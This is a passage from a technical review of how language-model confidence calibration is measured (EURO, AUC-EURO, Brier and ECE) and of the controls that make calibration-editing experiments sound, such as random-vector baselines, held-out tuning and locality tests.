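Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, score confidence by the decisions it would lead to. Let u be a risk level between 0 and 1. A user accepts an answer if its confidence is above u and rejects it otherwise. Accepting a right answer earns 1 − u points, rejecting a wrong one earns u, and mistakes earn nothing. A high u means that accepting a wrong answer is the costlier mistake. (A penalty of 3 points per error, as in the earlier threshold rule, corresponds to u = 0.75.) Their measure, EURO, is the share of the available points that the user gets:

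EURO(u) = [(1 − u) × right answers accepted + u × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − u) × right answers + u × wrong answers]

EURO stands for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle", where the oracle is a judge who never makes a mistake. AUC-EURO is the average EURO over all risk levels from 0 to 1. Nikas and colleagues call this measure the "utility score".

The paper compares four ways of assigning confidence when half of a model's answers are right. Most of the numbers below follow from the definitions and are not in the paper's text.

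| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 for right answers, 0.25 for wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A random number between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The second method separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but it has the worst ECE of the four. AUC-EURO puts it second.

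The last two columns add up to 1, and this isn't a coincidence. A user accepts a wrong answer with confidence p at every risk level below p and loses u points each time. Averaged over all risk levels, the loss is p²/2. For a right answer it is (1 − p)²/2. The average loss per answer is therefore half the Brier score. When half the answers are right, the most a user could earn is also half a point per answer at every risk level, so AUC-EURO is exactly 1 minus the Brier score. At other accuracies, the available points vary with u and the match is no longer exact. (This derivation is not in the paper.)

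Compared with the Brier score, AUC-EURO mainly adds a breakdown by risk. Subramani and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of six models to predict whether their answers were right. On MMLU, the models' raw confidence had an average EURO of 0.90 when the risk was low and 0.54 when it was high. Classifiers on late layers scored 0.91 and 0.80, so nearly all the improvement came at high risk. On a test of tool calling, a post-hoc method that replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of answers with similar scores had a smooth ECE of 0.02 and an AUC-EURO of 0.78. The best classifier had a worse smooth ECE (0.06) but a better AUC-EURO (0.88). When the models summarized scientific papers, the classifiers hardly improved on post-hoc calibration by either measure.

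A constant forecast scores an AUC-EURO of 0.75 when half the answers are right, and more at any other accuracy. On AmbigQA, models fine-tuned with DART or plain LoRA scored about 0.78 and got roughly half the answers right, so a constant forecast would have achieved most of their improvement over the original model's 0.54.

### Controls for a sound test

Even with good measures, an improvement can come from something other than the intended change. The basic control for steering is to test random vectors of equal size. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, random vectors produced a good part of the drop in confident wrong answers on one dataset. "Equal size" can mean equal length, but Sadeghi and Becker's approach of matching the effect on unrelated text is stricter, because vectors of the same length can disturb a model much more in one direction than in another.

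Training needs an equivalent control, such as the random directions that Nikas and colleagues substituted in DART. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets matched to their questions, and another on the same kind of targets shuffled across questions. The second copy learns the format and the usual range of confidence, but not which questions deserve more confidence.

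The edit should also be selective. Nikas and colleagues measured selectivity for their ambiguity directions. The equivalent for correctness is the fall in confidence on wrong answers minus the fall on right ones. Li and colleagues measured both sides of this by counting the wrong and right "yes" responses that their method changed to "no".

Accuracy should stay the same, or at least appear next to the calibration results. If it changes, so does the outcome variance, and Brier scores are no longer directly comparable. At 50% accuracy a constant forecast scores 0.25, and at 90% it scores 0.09. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends a skill score, the relative improvement over the constant:

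skill = 1 − Brier / (a(1 − a))

For the PopQA ratings above, this is 8% for Qwen with steering and about −1% for Llama with mean ablation, if Llama's accuracy was 20%.

A change in answer format can look like a change in accuracy. In the Gemma experiment, the original model answered multiple-choice questions with "Answer: C", the trained copy wrote "c." followed by the text of the option, and the shuffled copy mostly wrote long explanations. The grading program could parse only 66 of the shuffled copy's 498 responses. Nikas and colleagues counted any reply without a readable answer and confidence as a wrong answer with full confidence. This rule prevents an edit from improving the score by making replies to difficult questions unreadable, but it can also make a formatting problem look like a calibration problem, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA after both kinds of fine-tuning.

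Correctness directions differ so much between datasets that an edit also has to work on data it wasn't built from, as DART did on TruthfulQA. Nikas and colleagues also chose each method's settings on questions separate from the test questions. For TruthfulQA, they divided 684 questions into ten groups, chose the settings using nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. They chose the settings with the highest AUC-EURO, which is safer than choosing those with the lowest ECE because it doesn't favor a collapse toward the average. Separate data matter in particular for choosing steering strength, because the strength with the lowest ECE can vary by model and dataset. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it was 0.5 for Qwen on PopQA, 0.6 for Llama on PopQA and 0.8 for Llama on MMLU.

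A single measure of confidence is not enough either. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels such as "mostly guessing", and for a choice between answering and passing, where a wrong answer lost the model two points. The correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When the models had rated an answer at 90 or higher, they still chose to pass 27% of the time. An edit that improves one of these measures may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. In *Not One Belief* (2026), when a user tried to talk a model into changing its answer, the ECE of its verbalized confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while the ECE of its likelihoods rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The fall was not a real improvement, because verbalized confidence stayed about 0.3 below accuracy.

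The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the surrounding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) holds the answers fixed and reads their token probabilities in three contexts, including after "Answer:" and after "Guess:", to see how much the context changes the comparison with verbalized confidence. A study of an edit could do the same to check that its result holds across prompts.

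Edits to the weights need a locality test, which measures how they affect questions they weren't meant to change. A locality test exposed SoftEdit's main weakness. For calibration, the test should cover confidence as well as answers, because a model can give the same answer with a very different probability. DART penalizes changes outside the ambiguity directions to limit side effects, but only at one layer and during training, so it still needs a test on unrelated questions.

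The most demanding control combines the edit with post-hoc calibration. Researchers use held-out answers to fit the same kind of calibrator to the original and edited models, then compare the results. If the edit only rescaled confidence, its advantage should disappear. In experiments by Nikas and colleagues, fine-tuning often passed this test and steering rarely did. They compared each method with the original model question by question and corrected for running nine such tests per method, which matters when the remaining differences are small. If the edit relies on a probe, as Miao and Ungar's two-stage steering does, the comparison should also include the probe's own calibrated output.
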